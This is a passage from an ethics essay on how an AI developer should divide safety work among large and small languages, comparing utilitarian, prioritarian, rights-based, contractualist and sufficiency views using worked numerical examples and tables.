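### Can a small language be outvoted for ever?

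Each new model brings new failures. If every release restored the original risks and the developer had ten tranches to allocate each time, L and S would always get all ten. People in T might never get any, however dangerous the product was for them.

A utilitarian would reply that the people in L are individuals too. Spending the first tranche on T instead of L prevents 4 serious harms rather than 450, and each of those 450 people loses as much as each of the 4. Considering small languages one at a time can also be misleading. A thousand languages like T would have 100 million users and 8,000 serious harms a year, nearly five times as many as L and S combined. Any method that cut the risk in all of them by a tenth would prevent 800 harms, more than the first tranche in L.

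That is a good answer when a low-effort or shared method exists. When none does, the utilitarian has to accept that the risk in T may stay a thousand times as high as in L, because none of the four elements gives any weight to inequality itself.

### Harms that nobody records

The calculation also needs numbers that developers mostly lack. Suppose, as before, that people report half the harms in L but only one in 50 in S. A developer that relied on reports would expect a tranche to prevent 225 harms in L and 8 in S. Even if its only aim were to prevent the most harm, it would spend five tranches on L before spending any on S, as it would under revenue weighting.

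Utilitarianism doesn't require this mistake, because an unreported harm still counts. A developer with no data on a language should use its best estimate and consider paying for a better one. Suppose it has already spent one tranche on L and thinks the risk in S is equally likely to be 80 or 5 in a million. A tranche in S would prevent 400 harms if the risk is high and 25 if it is low, an average of 212.5, so the developer would choose L, where the next tranche prevents 225. If it tested S first, it could spend the tranche there when the risk was high and on L when it was low, preventing 312.5 harms on average. That is 87.5 more than it would prevent without the test, an increase of more than a third.

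In practice, the developer's own staff will make the estimates, and they know more about L and have commercial reasons to worry about it. A utilitarian calculation can't correct for that bias unless someone measures the risk in S.

### Rare catastrophes

Everyday harms might also be a small part of the total. Suppose weak safeguards in low-resource languages add a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10 million people. That is 1,000 expected deaths a year, more than all the serious harms in L. If the chance were 1 in 10 million, there would be one expected death a year. Nobody currently knows which probability is closer to the truth, so a utilitarian budget could depend mainly on a guess.

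If the larger figure were right, the number of people who speak a language would hardly matter, but the developer would still have to estimate how much the next tranche would lower the chance of an attack. Since attackers can switch between weak languages, a filter that covered all of them might lower that chance more than training in one. Lemofouet and colleagues cite work in which translating a message before classifying it was more accurate than using a multilingual classifier in most low-resource languages. A filter that relied on translation would probably be least reliable where machine translation is poor.

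If catastrophic risk dominated the calculation, a developer could follow the utilitarian rule without reducing most of the everyday risk in low-resource languages. A patient could still get the wrong dose of a medicine from an answer in Tigrinya, for example.

### Where public money would do the most good

Governments could use the same reasoning when they pay for language work. In an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, the former Swiss diplomat Christian Schlaepfer argues that market forces have not closed the gap between languages and are unlikely to. Schlaepfer considers large investments in thousands of languages unrealistic, and instead calls on policymakers to set criteria for which investments would bring "the most benefit for the most people" and to involve the language communities in designing the models. The proposal covers AI's usefulness and accessibility as well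 as its safety.

The language in which safety work would reach the most people may not be the one in which it would do the most good. The first round of safety work in L would reach nine times as many people as the first round in S, but each person reached in S would gain eight times as much. A utilitarian would multiply the number of people by the benefit to each, which puts L slightly ahead.

A government should probably still start with S, because companies already have commercial reasons to protect people in L. If companies had paid for five tranches in L, a sixth would prevent only 14 harms, while the first in S would prevent 400. The government would prevent fewer than 400 if companies responded by cancelling work in S that they would otherwise have paid for.

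## What changes if the worst off come first?

A utilitarian gives the first tranche to L because it would prevent 450 serious harms there, against 400 in S. S would come first if a harm to someone in S counted 13% more than the same harm to someone in L, and prioritarians think harms to people with worse lives count for more.

The standard illustration is the philosopher Thomas Nagel's case of a parent who could move to a suburb, where a healthy child would flourish, or to a city, where a second child with a painful disability could get special treatment. The suburb would benefit the healthy child more than the city would benefit the other. Parfit (1991), in *Equality or Priority?*, put rough numbers on the choice. The healthy child's well-being would be 25 in the suburb and 20 in the city, and the other child's would be 9 in the suburb and 10 in the city. A utilitarian picks the suburb,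 where the total is 34 instead of 30. A parent who picks the city may be following what Parfit called the Priority View, now better known as prioritarianism.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines the view more exactly. Utilitarians rank outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, Σwᵢ, while prioritarians rank them by Σg(wᵢ), where g rises with well-being but more and more slowly. An extra unit of well-being therefore adds more to the total when it goes to someone who has less.

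### Priority and equality

Prioritarians and egalitarians would often help the same people, but for different reasons. Egalitarians of the kind Parfit mainly discusses think it bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. Prioritarians care how badly off a person is, whatever anyone else has. Parfit compares this to breathing at high altitude. People up a mountain find it harder to breathe than people below them, but they would find it just as hard if nobody were below.

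Egalitarians and prioritarians disagree about closing a gap by making the better off worse off. Suppose the developer removed protections in L until its users faced the same risk as users in S, 80 in a million. That would close the gap between them, but it would also cause 6,300 more serious harms a year in L and make nobody in S or T safer. A prioritarian would see nothing good in the change. Most egalitarians would call it a disaster overall, because they care about total well-being as well as equality, but they would have to say that it was an improvement in one respect. Many people find that absurd, and Parfit named this the Levelling Down Objection.

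The egalitarian Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that the objection is less devastating than many have thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Temkin traces its appeal to the assumption that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for somebody. That assumption seems wrong in other cases. Suppose a woman can either conceive a child now whose life will be barely worth living, or wait and have a different child who will be happy. Waiting seems better, though the first child would never exist and so would gain nothing from it. Parfit himself wrote in *Another Defence of the Priority View* (2012) that the objection has considerable force but is not decisive.

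This danger is a practical one for AI developers because it is easy to set a target for closing a gap. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that researchers who enforce equal results between groups have adopted strict egalitarianism by default, and that this does avoidable harm to everyone involved. Good safety work can also widen a gap. The training that Krasnodębska and colleagues tested greatly improved safety in both groups of European languages, but left a gap between them where there had been almost none. A developer whose only target was equality between languages would have to count that as a step backwards.

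The objection doesn't apply to a second kind of egalitarian Parfit describes, who thinks inequality is unjust only when it results from wrongdoing. If a gust of wind scatters resources we were about to share equally, then on some versions of this view nobody has to correct the resulting inequality, because nobody did anything wrong. A developer might likewise argue that it doesn't have to make up for the shortage of Tigrinya text on the internet, but it couldn't use that argument for a lack of Tigrinya annotators if it chose to hire them only for other languages.

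Prioritarians and egalitarians can agree on a budget in practice. The encyclopedia describes a theorem that any prioritarian ranking can be rewritten as total well-being minus some measure of inequality. An egalitarian who never lets equality outweigh a loss to everyone could therefore rank the developer's options exactly as a prioritarian does.

### How much more should a harm in S count?

The Priority View doesn't say how much priority to give. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, favour a family of functions named after the economist Anthony Atkinson:

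g(w) = w^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

The number γ (gamma) is above zero, and the larger it is, the stronger the priority. When γ is 1, the formula is replaced by the logarithm of w. A small loss to someone in S then matters more than an equal loss to someone in L by a factor of

(well-being in L ÷ well-being in S)^γ

Suppose people in L live on $30,000 a year and people in S and T on $3,000, and that each tenfold rise in income adds one unit of well-being, counting from a bare subsistence of $300. People in L then have a well-being of 2 and people in S have 1. Harms in S get a weight of 2 if γ is 1, and 4 if γ is 2.

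S gets the first tranche if its weight is above 1.125, since 400 times the weight must exceed 450. With people in L twice as well off, any γ above 0.17 is enough. If safety work spreads, so that a tranche in L also removes a tenth of the risk in S, the threshold rises to a weight of about 1.41, or a γ of 0.49, which is still mild. Nagel's parent, with Parfit's numbers, would still choose the suburb at a γ of 1 and would switch to the city only when γ was nearly 2.

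A tranche in T prevents 4 harms, so it beats a tranche in L only if the weight is above 112, which requires a γ of about 6.8. No amount of priority for the worse off would give T the first tranche, because people in S are just as poor, face the same risk and are a hundred times as numerous.

Giving moderate priority to the worst off changes the order of the work more than it changes the final budget. The table shows how ten tranches are divided depending on how much a harm in S or T counts compared with one in L, with no spread between languages.

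| Weight of a harm in S or T | Tranches in L | Tranches in S | Tranches in T | Serious harms left a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (utilitarian) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 61 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 61 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 127 |
| 100 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 457 |

With a weight of 2, the developer spends on S first but ends up with the same budget as a utilitarian. With a weight of 10, it accepts 84 more harms in L to prevent 19 more in S. A developer with ten tranches to spend could therefore leave the argument between utilitarians and mild prioritarians unsettled, but a developer with only one could not, because the two views would spend it differently.

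The simple ratio behind these weights holds only for small losses, and a grave injury is a large one. If the victim loses 0.4 units, the weight at a γ of 1 is 2.29 instead of 2, because the injury leaves a person in S much closer to zero.

The priority given to the worse off also depends on where the scale's zero is set. If the scale started at $1,000 instead of $300, people in L would be about 3.1 times as well off as people in S, and if it started at $100, about 1.7 times. Utilitarian totals wouldn't change, since they depend only on how much people gain and lose. Adler and Treich suggest putting the zero at or below the worst condition anyone could be in, partly because the formula doesn't work for negative numbers. Someone very close to zero gets almost unlimited priority, so if a developer set the zero too high, a few people could take up the whole budget. In this example, all three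 starting points give a weight above 1.41 when γ is 1, so S comes first with each.

A developer also cannot find γ by asking how cautious people are with their own money. Adler and Treich insist that γ expresses a moral view about inequality between people, which is different from a person's dislike of gambling.

### Who are the worst off?

The people with the least protection are often not the people with the least money, although the two groups have been the same in the discussion so far. Grok was least safe in English, so a rule that prioritized the language with the worst safety score would direct xAI's next round of safety work to English. Slovenian and Czech were among the low-resource languages in the European experiment, but most of their speakers are well off by world standards.

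Prioritarians usually take "the worst off" to mean people whose lives are worse, and a high risk from a chatbot makes a life only very slightly worse. Suppose people in L and S were equally prosperous and differed only in their AI risk. Over fifty years of use, about 0.4% of people in S would suffer a serious harm, compared with 0.05% in L. If each harm destroyed half of a person's lifetime well-being, the average loss would be 0.2% in S and 0.025% in L, so people in L would be better off by a factor of 1.00175. γ would then have to be about 67 to raise the weight above 1.125. At that level, a small loss to one person would outweigh the same loss to each of 10²⁰ people who were twice as well off.

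An eightfold difference in AI risk is therefore almost no reason, on its own, for a prioritarian to favour S. The reason must be that people in S are poorer, have worse health, or live where nobody puts things right after an injury. Weak remedies can be counted twice by mistake. If a family's wrongly stopped welfare payment takes a year to restore instead of a week, the harm is bigger, and a utilitarian would count that too. Prioritarians may give the harm extra weight because the family was already badly off, but they shouldn't add more for the longer wait, which is already included in the size of the harm.

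Language is also only a rough indicator of poverty. Suppose a tenth of L's users were as poor as the poor in S, and half of S's users were as comfortable as most people in L. Each tranche would then help both poor and comfortable users, and the weight at which S goes first would rise from 1.125 to about 1.32. The correction could be larger for a real product, since the poorest speakers of a language may have no phone on which to use a chatbot, while many poor people in India and Kenya use chatbots in English.

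Parfit also asks whether "worse off" should refer to a whole life or to the present moment, or whether priority should go to the most urgent needs instead. He imagines two programmes, one that slightly relieves a painful illness among the rich and one that subsidises seaside holidays for the poor. The holidays are the larger benefit and go to people with worse lives, but some would still treat the illness first. Parfit doesn't find that absurd, though he sets it aside as a different view. A developer would face the same problem choosing between a suicidal teenager in a prosperous country and a labourer in S who might lose a month's wages to a scam. Someone who puts urgent needs first would start with the teenager. A prioritarian who looks at whole lives might do so too, if the danger was great enough, but would give the labourer's loss extra weight.

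### Weighing chances or weighing results

Before the developer acts, nobody knows which users will be hurt. Under what the encyclopedia calls ex ante prioritarianism, we calculate each person's expected well-being and give extra weight to people with poor prospects. Under ex post prioritarianism, we give extra weight to people who end up badly off in each possible outcome, then average over the outcomes. The legal scholar Matthew Adler takes the ex post approach in his proposals for public policy, as Voorhoeve explains in a review of Adler's work.

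If people in L and S differed only in their AI risk, the ex post version would give S no priority. A person injured in L would end up as badly off as a person injured in S, so each harm would count the same and L would come out ahead, 450 to 400. The example in which γ had to reach 67 used the ex ante version, which does account for the slightly worse prospects of people in S.

The versions can also differ on whether to adopt a safety measure at all. Suppose a stricter filter in S would prevent 400 serious harms a year, each of which would lower its victim's well-being by 0.4 units, or 160 in total. It would also turn away enough harmless questions to lower the well-being of all 10 million users by 0.000018 units each, or 180 in total. Every user's prospects are slightly worse with the filter, so it should be rejected under the ex ante version. Under the ex post version with a γ of 1, it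 should be adopted. The 400 harms have a weighted total of 204 because the victims would end up so much worse off than everyone else, while the weighted total of the small losses is still 180.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) based an objection on this feature of the ex post version in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*. In the encyclopedia's example, Anandi will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal probability, and has to be treated before anyone knows which. The treatment for the severe impairment would leave her at 4 if she turned out to have it and at 7 if she had the slight one. The other treatment would leave her at 2 or 10. The second is better for her on average, at 6 compared with 5.5. But if g is the square root, the first scores 2.32 and the second 2.29, so the ex post prioritarian prescribes the treatment that gives Anandi worse prospects, even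 though nobody else gains. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the extra weight belongs only where different people's interests compete, and that prioritarians treat one person's two possible futures as if they were two people.

Some prioritarians now restrict their view to conflicts between people. Others say the result is right, since it is more urgent to help Anandi if she turns out badly off. *In Defence of the Priority View* (Porter 2012) also argues against Otsuka and Voorhoeve. Parfit's reply uses two strangers, Tom and Ted. One is very badly off and the other very well off, but we don't know which. We can raise the badly off one from 10 to 20, or the well off one from 80 to 91. The second act gives both men better prospects, yet Otsuka agrees that we should choose the first. Parfit points out that the choice looks the same to Tom as it would if he were the only person involved. If it is wrong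 to gamble with Tom's welfare when Ted is involved, it is hard to see why it would be right when Tom is alone.

Switching to the ex ante version avoids the objection but creates a different problem. Suppose that under one policy, a coin toss decides whether Carlie ends up at 80 and Dave at 20, or the reverse. Under a second policy, each ends up at 50. The ex ante version ranks the policies equally, because each person has an expected 50 under both. Yet a prioritarian already knows that the first policy will have the worse result however the coin lands.

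A safety budget is closer to the case of Tom and Ted than to the case of Anandi. With 10 million users in S, the developer can be nearly certain that hundreds will be seriously hurt, even though it can't say who. Otsuka and Voorhoeve's objection therefore gives the developer little reason to drop priority for people who end up badly off. But the filter is still awkward to defend, because every user in S would have a self-interested reason to vote against it.

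### If only the worst off count

As γ rises without limit, prioritarianism approaches maximin, under which only the worst position counts. Applied to AI risk, maximin cannot determine where the first tranche should go. Whether S or T gets it, people in the other still face a risk of 80 in a million. Under maximin, a tranche in L is no worse than either, because it also leaves the highest risk at 80 in a million.

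Philosophers usually repair the rule by comparing the next worst position whenever there is a tie, and call the result leximin. Under leximin, the first tranche goes to S, since that leaves 100,000 people at the highest risk instead of 10 million. The second goes to T, where it prevents 4 harms, even though it would have prevented 450 in L. After ten tranches, L has received two, S four and T four, and there are 276 serious harms a year, compared with 61 under the utilitarian allocation. If leximin were applied to whole lives instead of AI risk, people in L would get nothing as long as people in S and T were poorer, and the total would rise to 925.

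In the encyclopedia's example against leximin, a man called Darsh and a group of other people all have a serious chronic illness, and Darsh also gets headaches. One pill can either stop his headaches from getting slightly worse or cure everyone else of the illness. Under leximin, Darsh gets the pill, however large the group is.

The economist John Harsanyi attacked maximin as a rule for uncertain choices. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), he imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst result of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so under maximin the New Yorker should stay home, however small the chance of a crash. A developer that followed the rule this way would base its whole safety budget on the worst possible disaster, even if that disaster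 was extremely unlikely.

The principle John Rawls defended for society has a narrower purpose than maximin, with which he is often associated. His difference principle, which Pettit (1974) quotes in a review of *A Theory of Justice*, requires social and economic inequalities to be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged". Rawls (1971) intended his principles for the basic structure of society, meaning its main political and economic institutions. A company's safety budget is not obviously part of that structure, so a developer can't settle its allocation by citing Rawls. The principle applies more directly to the laws and markets within which developers compete.

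Even if applied by analogy, the difference principle would not forbid giving L better protection. Kuppler and colleagues explain that the principle lets productive people have more when this does the most for those who have least. If revenue protected in L would pay for extra work in S, the principle could favour starting with L.

### Average and worst-case scores

Developers and researchers already choose between these ideas, perhaps without noticing, when they summarise a model's safety in a single number. Yong and colleagues took published harmlessness scores in up to ten languages and added each model's lowest score to its average. The models date from 2022 and 2023, so the figures are weak evidence about current products.

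| Model | Average score | Lowest score | Language with the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.56 | 62.6 | Bengali |
| PaLM-2 | 82.17 | 70.1 | Japanese |
| Llama 2 | 77.53 | 63.5 | Hindi |
| Vicuna | 69.32 | 18.4 | Bengali |

ChatGPT is the safest model when ranked by average score, but Google's PaLM-2 is the safest when ranked by lowest score. PaLM-2 was safer than ChatGPT in only two of the ten languages, Hindi and Bengali, but in Bengali it was ahead by 15.5 points.

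Neither column follows a moral theory very closely. The average gives Bengali and German equal weight, regardless of how many people speak them or how much harm an unsafe answer does, so it isn't the utilitarian's total. The lowest score identifies a language, not the people with the worst lives. Going by that score, Google would have worked on Japanese next, though its speakers are much richer on average than Bengali speakers. A prioritarian would probably have liked PaLM-2's advantage in Bengali, then asked whether more work on Bengali would do more good than work on Japanese.

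A worst-case score is still useful for flagging poor results that an average can hide. Vicuna averaged 69.32, but it scored 94.0 in English and 18.4 in Bengali. The worst-case score can also reward a developer for not testing some languages. Llama 2 appears to beat ChatGPT on this measure, by 63.5 to 62.6, only because it has no scores for Arabic or Bengali. In the eight languages where both models have scores, ChatGPT's lowest is 79.0.

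## Does everyone have a claim to a minimum of protection?

A utilitarian or mildly prioritarian developer would have left the yearly risk in T at 80 in a million after spending ten tranches. It could defend the budget by pointing to the injuries it prevented in L and S. A user in T might reply that the developer prevented other people's injuries while still offering her a dangerous product. On rights-based views, a developer that exposes her to a serious risk it could have avoided owes her a justification.

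### A right against risk

Henry Shue argued in *Basic Rights* (1980) that a right entitles people to demand a guarantee against standard threats. He considered physical security a basic right because nobody can enjoy any other right without it. The guarantee is limited to standard threats because no society could protect people from every conceivable danger. A wrong dose suggested by a chatbot was hardly a standard threat to anyone's health five years ago, but it may be becoming one where people ask a chatbot because they have no doctor. Shue's argument is mainly about what people can demand of their societies, and it leaves open whether a private company owes them the same.

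Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes a prima facie right not to be exposed to a risk of harm. The right holds against anyone whose actions endanger others, unless something overrides it. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who will have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which will give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths instead of 10. Hansson says a rational manager might still refuse to sacrifice the repairman because it would be unfair to him, but doesn't say the manager must release the gas.

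The average risk across L, S and T is about 17 in a million, and a company might show that the product's total benefits outweigh it. Under Hansson's approach, the company would also have to justify exposing each user in S to a risk of 80 in a million.

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek makes a similar demand in *Imposing Risk* (2017). According to Kenneth Simons's review in Jotwell, Oberdiek thinks we have to give a risk its gravest description when we justify it to those who bear it. On this view, a mining company should consider the danger to coal miners, not the lower average danger to people living in coal country. Simons asks where this should stop, because miners in poor health face a higher risk still. A developer would have the same difficulty with a suicidal teenager in S, whose risk is far above the average there.

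Oberdiek also thinks a risk can wrong people who are never hurt, because it takes away safe options they would otherwise have. A trap on a path makes walking there unsafe even if nobody steps in it. Simons doubts that this is the main complaint. If a surgeon leaves behind a sponge that could cause fatal bleeding whatever the patient does, the sponge doesn't make any of the patient's options less safe relative to the others, but the surgeon has obviously wronged the patient.

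### Would such a right forbid ordinary life?

Almost everything people do puts somebody else at some risk. Smith's *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition* gives the example of making toast, which has perhaps a one in billions chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. If the neighbour has a right against every risk, making toast seems to be forbidden. Releasing any chatbot seems to be forbidden too, since one of its answers will eventually hurt someone.

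Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines two ways to avoid this paralysis. One is to limit the right to risks above a threshold. With a threshold of 50 in a million, users in S and T would have a complaint and users in L would not. But Smith describes a man who picks one of 100,000 revolvers, only one of which has a bullet in one of its six chambers, then aims it at someone who is asleep and pulls the trigger. The chance of a shot is 1 in 600,000, which is below the threshold, but hardly anyone would deny that the sleeper has a complaint.

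Thresholds also work badly when a risk is spread over many people. Smith discusses a case in which someone can dump a chemical either in a pond, where it has a one in a thousand chance of harming one neighbour, or in a river, where it has a one in a million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. Dumping it in the river is much worse, because there is about a 63% chance that somebody gets hurt, but a threshold between the two individual risks would protect only the neighbour. In the running example, under a threshold of 50 in a million, the model could seriously harm 900 people a year in L without infringing anyone's right.

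The other option, which the philosopher David McCarthy takes, is to accept that every risk infringes a right but allow good reasons to override that right. Smith worries that this makes rights very easy to override, because wanting toast would be enough. Smith thinks the solution is to separate how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be.

Hansson's solution is to permit a risk when it belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. A rule that permitted any risk with a larger total benefit would let a company endanger one person for another's profit. Requiring each risk to bring a larger benefit to the person exposed would end all traffic, because a pedestrian gains nothing from most of the cars that pass. But the pedestrian may gain from a system in which everyone can drive, and from distant factories that endanger their own neighbours.

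The requirement of equity addresses a society in which one class does the dangerous work and another gets most of the benefit. The workers may still be slightly better off than they would be outside that society, but Hansson thinks they can demand a fair share of its advantages. People in S are in a somewhat similar position, because the chatbot may well do each of them more good than harm, yet people in L get the same product at an eighth of the risk. Hansson calls the rule a preliminary proposal and gives no formula for a fair share, so the rule supports a complaint from people in S but doesn't settle how much protection they should get.

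Users can accept only the risks they know about, and developers rarely publish safety results by language. This weakens any claim by a developer that users accept the risk when they open the app.

### Comparing complaints one at a time

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism is a more exact account of what it means to justify something to each person. It holds that an act is right if it follows from a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. A person can reject a principle only for personal reasons, such as the burden it would place on them, and cannot add other people's reasons to their own. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates this with a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing any number of people a mild headache. Nobody with a headache has a complaint nearly as strong as Ann's, so under contractualism we should save Ann.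 A utilitarian would let her die to prevent enough headaches.

Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, compares people's prospects before anybody knows who will be hurt. In one of Frick's examples, which Rüger discusses, a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the expected value for each child is 8 with the first vaccine and 9.99 with the second. Frick chooses the second, because we could tell every child's parents that we had done what was best for their child.

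A contractualist who looks at outcomes would choose the first vaccine. We can be practically certain that the second will leave some children dead, and a dead child has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Scanlon took this approach but has since changed his position, crediting Frick's work.

The two versions give different answers about the first tranche. If claims are judged by prospects, the tranche would cut each user's risk by 40 in a million in S, against 5 in a million in L. A user in S therefore has a claim eight times as strong. L has more users, but their claims can't be added together, so S comes before L. Users in T have claims exactly as strong as those in S, but Scanlon lets numbers break ties, which favours S. A second tranche in S would cut the risk by only 20 in a million, so that tranche goes to T.

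If we judge by outcomes, someone seriously hurt in L has the same complaint as someone seriously hurt in S or T. We again break the tie by counting people, and L comes first because a tranche there would spare 450 people rather than 400. Rüger thinks that contractualists who look at outcomes should also consider how likely the larger number is to be hurt. If the risks to different users are independent, a tranche in L would spare more people than a tranche in S in about 95% of years, which still favours L.

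The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out a close parallel in public health, the tension between saving more people and saving those most at risk. In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) argues that comparing people's prospects matches our intuitions in many such cases, though perhaps not all.

The theory certainly goes wrong in some cases. If L had 900 million users instead of 90 million, a tranche spent on it would prevent 4,500 serious harms, and S would still come first. Frick admits a similar problem in the case of Jones, a trapped miner. The money for his rescue could instead cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners. Frick would save Jones, whose claim is far stronger than any one colleague's, although the safety work would save two lives on average. With 1,000 other miners, it would save 20. Frick agrees that the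 theory then "goes too far" and corrects it by also considering people's total well-being. Rüger objects that any theory could escape its bad results this way.

Rüger also argues that comparing prospects brings back the adding up that contractualists wanted to avoid. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate boxes and will either kill the one in the weakest box or slightly disfigure the other 25. If we know that Zeta is in the weakest box, contractualists say we must save her. If nobody knows who is in it, each hostage has better prospects if the villain kills whoever is in the weakest box (an expected 9.62 on the ten-point scale, compared with 9.52). Frick's view then requires letting that hostage die, even though the injuries at stake are the same in both cases.

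Looking only at outcomes also has bad results, which an AI developer would soon face. Suppose a filter would spare one user in S a grave injury by making the model refuse ten million harmless questions about cooking. No cook loses much, so the injured user has the strongest complaint and the developer must install the filter. The same reasoning would soon leave the model unable to help with much. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (James 2012) describes the choice between the versions as a dilemma. Counting actual outcomes makes the risks of most public policy hard to justify, but if only expected outcomes count, it is unclear how contractualism differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

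Jussi Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms that people suffer and the risks they live under. One reason to count both is that, if only prospects mattered, someone hurt after the developer had made a fair decision would have no complaint. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* objects on this basis that the prospects version can't explain why victims of useful but risky practices should receive compensation.

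### Enough for everyone

A safety floor avoids some of these comparisons by setting one maximum risk for every user. It resembles the sufficiency principle Harry Frankfurt defended in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987). Frankfurt argued that morality requires each person to have enough, and that if everyone did, it wouldn't matter that some had more. In *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003), Roger Crisp gives absolute priority to people below a threshold of well-being, except where the benefits to them are trivial, and no priority to anyone above it.

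Frankfurt and Crisp were not writing about the risk from a single product. A millionaire who used the chatbot in S would be below the safety floor but far above any threshold Crisp might set. The right against risk is therefore a better basis for a floor. The millionaire has that right too, just as a rich tenant has a claim to safe wiring.

Suppose the floor is a risk of no more than 40 in a million. L already meets it, and S and T would each need one tranche to meet it. The table compares this rule with the others, assuming that the developer spends the remaining eight of its ten tranches wherever they prevent the most harm.

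| Rule | First tranche | Second tranche | Ten tranches (L, S, T) | Serious harms left a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent the most harm, or compare outcomes | L | S | 5, 5, 0 | 61 |
| Compare prospects | S | T | 2, 4, 4 | 276 |
| Floor of 40, then prevent the most harm | S | T | 5, 4, 1 | 82 |

Guaranteeing everyone a minimum of protection leaves far fewer people seriously hurt than comparing people's prospects without a cutoff, because it requires nothing more once people have enough. It leaves 21 more people seriously hurt each year than the utilitarian budget does.

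Much depends on where the floor is set. If it were 39 in a million instead of 40, S and T would each need two tranches. Hansson reports that the most common proposals for a level below which a lethal risk can be ignored are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, apparently over a lifetime. Someone who faces a yearly risk of 40 in a million for fifty years has about a 1 in 500 chance of serious harm, and even in L the chance is about 1 in 2,000. The comparison is loose because the example counts grave injuries instead of deaths, but it gives no support to 40 in particular. A developer would have to defend its figure to the people just above it. It would also have to measure the remaining risk, whereas an industry proposal for a minimum tier of multilingual testing concerns the work a developer does.

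A floor can also distract from cheaper improvements, because a partial reduction in risk helps people even if it leaves them below the floor. Frankfurt's medicine example is different. Ten people each need five units to survive, and there are only forty units. Equal shares would kill all ten, so it is better to give eight of them enough. The hypothetical $2,000 repair in T would make people there safer but leave them at 60 in a million, still short of the floor. A developer that counted only the people it had brought up to standard would count no benefit from the repair. Crisp's version does better, since benefits to people below the threshold count even if they don't lift anyone over it.

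### The claim of a very small language

T is the hardest case for anyone who believes that everyone has a claim to a minimum of protection. A developer might agree to prevent 4 serious harms in T instead of 450 in L, but speakers of thousands of other small languages could make the same claim.

Suppose the developer offers its model in a thousand languages like T, as well as in L and S, and has 50 tranches to allocate. If the floor has absolute priority, one tranche goes to S, 49 go to small languages, and none goes to L. The 49 tranches prevent 196 serious harms in total, while a single tranche in L would have prevented more than twice as many. Even then, 951 languages are still below the floor.

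A developer may not know whether anybody uses its model in some of these languages. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, argues that this matters if we compare outcomes. In one example, someone must choose between firing a revolver with one loaded chamber out of six at a person and destroying a box that has a one in six chance of containing someone. The expected loss of life is the same, but Zameska would destroy the box, because contractualists owe justification to actual people and the box may be empty. By that reasoning, people the developer knows to be using the model in T have a stronger claim than the possible users of another language. The argument would need a condition, however, because otherwise a developer could weaken people's claims by not finding out what languages its users speak.

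### When weaker claims can add up

One reply to the problem of T is to let some claims add up but not others. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, starts from two common judgements. Many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but they would save one person from death rather than spare any number a very minor harm. Mann (2026) defends a similar position, the Relevance View, in which weaker claims can together outweigh a stronger one only if they are close enough to it in strength.

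*On Limited Aggregation* sets out Voorhoeve's principle in steps. A person's claim is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim. We should then choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims.

The principle sets no threshold for how strong a claim must be to be relevant. Suppose it must be at least a tenth as strong as its strongest competitor, with strength measured by the cut in each user's risk, ignoring differences in wealth. At first, a user in L would gain an eighth as much as a user in S or T, so claims in L are relevant, and L gets the first tranche because its total is the largest. A second tranche in L would cut each user's risk by only 2.5 in a million, a sixteenth of what users in S and T could gain. Claims in L are then no longer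 relevant, and the next four tranches go to S. After that, claims in S are also only a sixteenth as strong as those in T, so T gets the sixth tranche.

This is a compromise. People in T wait for five tranches, whereas a utilitarian would make them wait for fourteen. After ten tranches, about 140 serious harms a year would remain, between the totals for the floor and for comparing prospects. But a thousand languages like T would still be a problem, because every tranche from the sixth on would go to another small language until all thousand had received one. Meanwhile the model would seriously harm 450 people a year in L, and a single tranche could have spared half of them.

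Oddly, T also affects the choice between L and S, even though T gets nothing itself. The developer could use the third tranche to prevent 225 harms in L or 200 in S. If those were the only languages, claims in L would be an eighth as strong as those in S, so they would count and L would get the tranche. With T available, the strongest claim is twice as strong as those in S, so claims in L no longer count and S gets the tranche.

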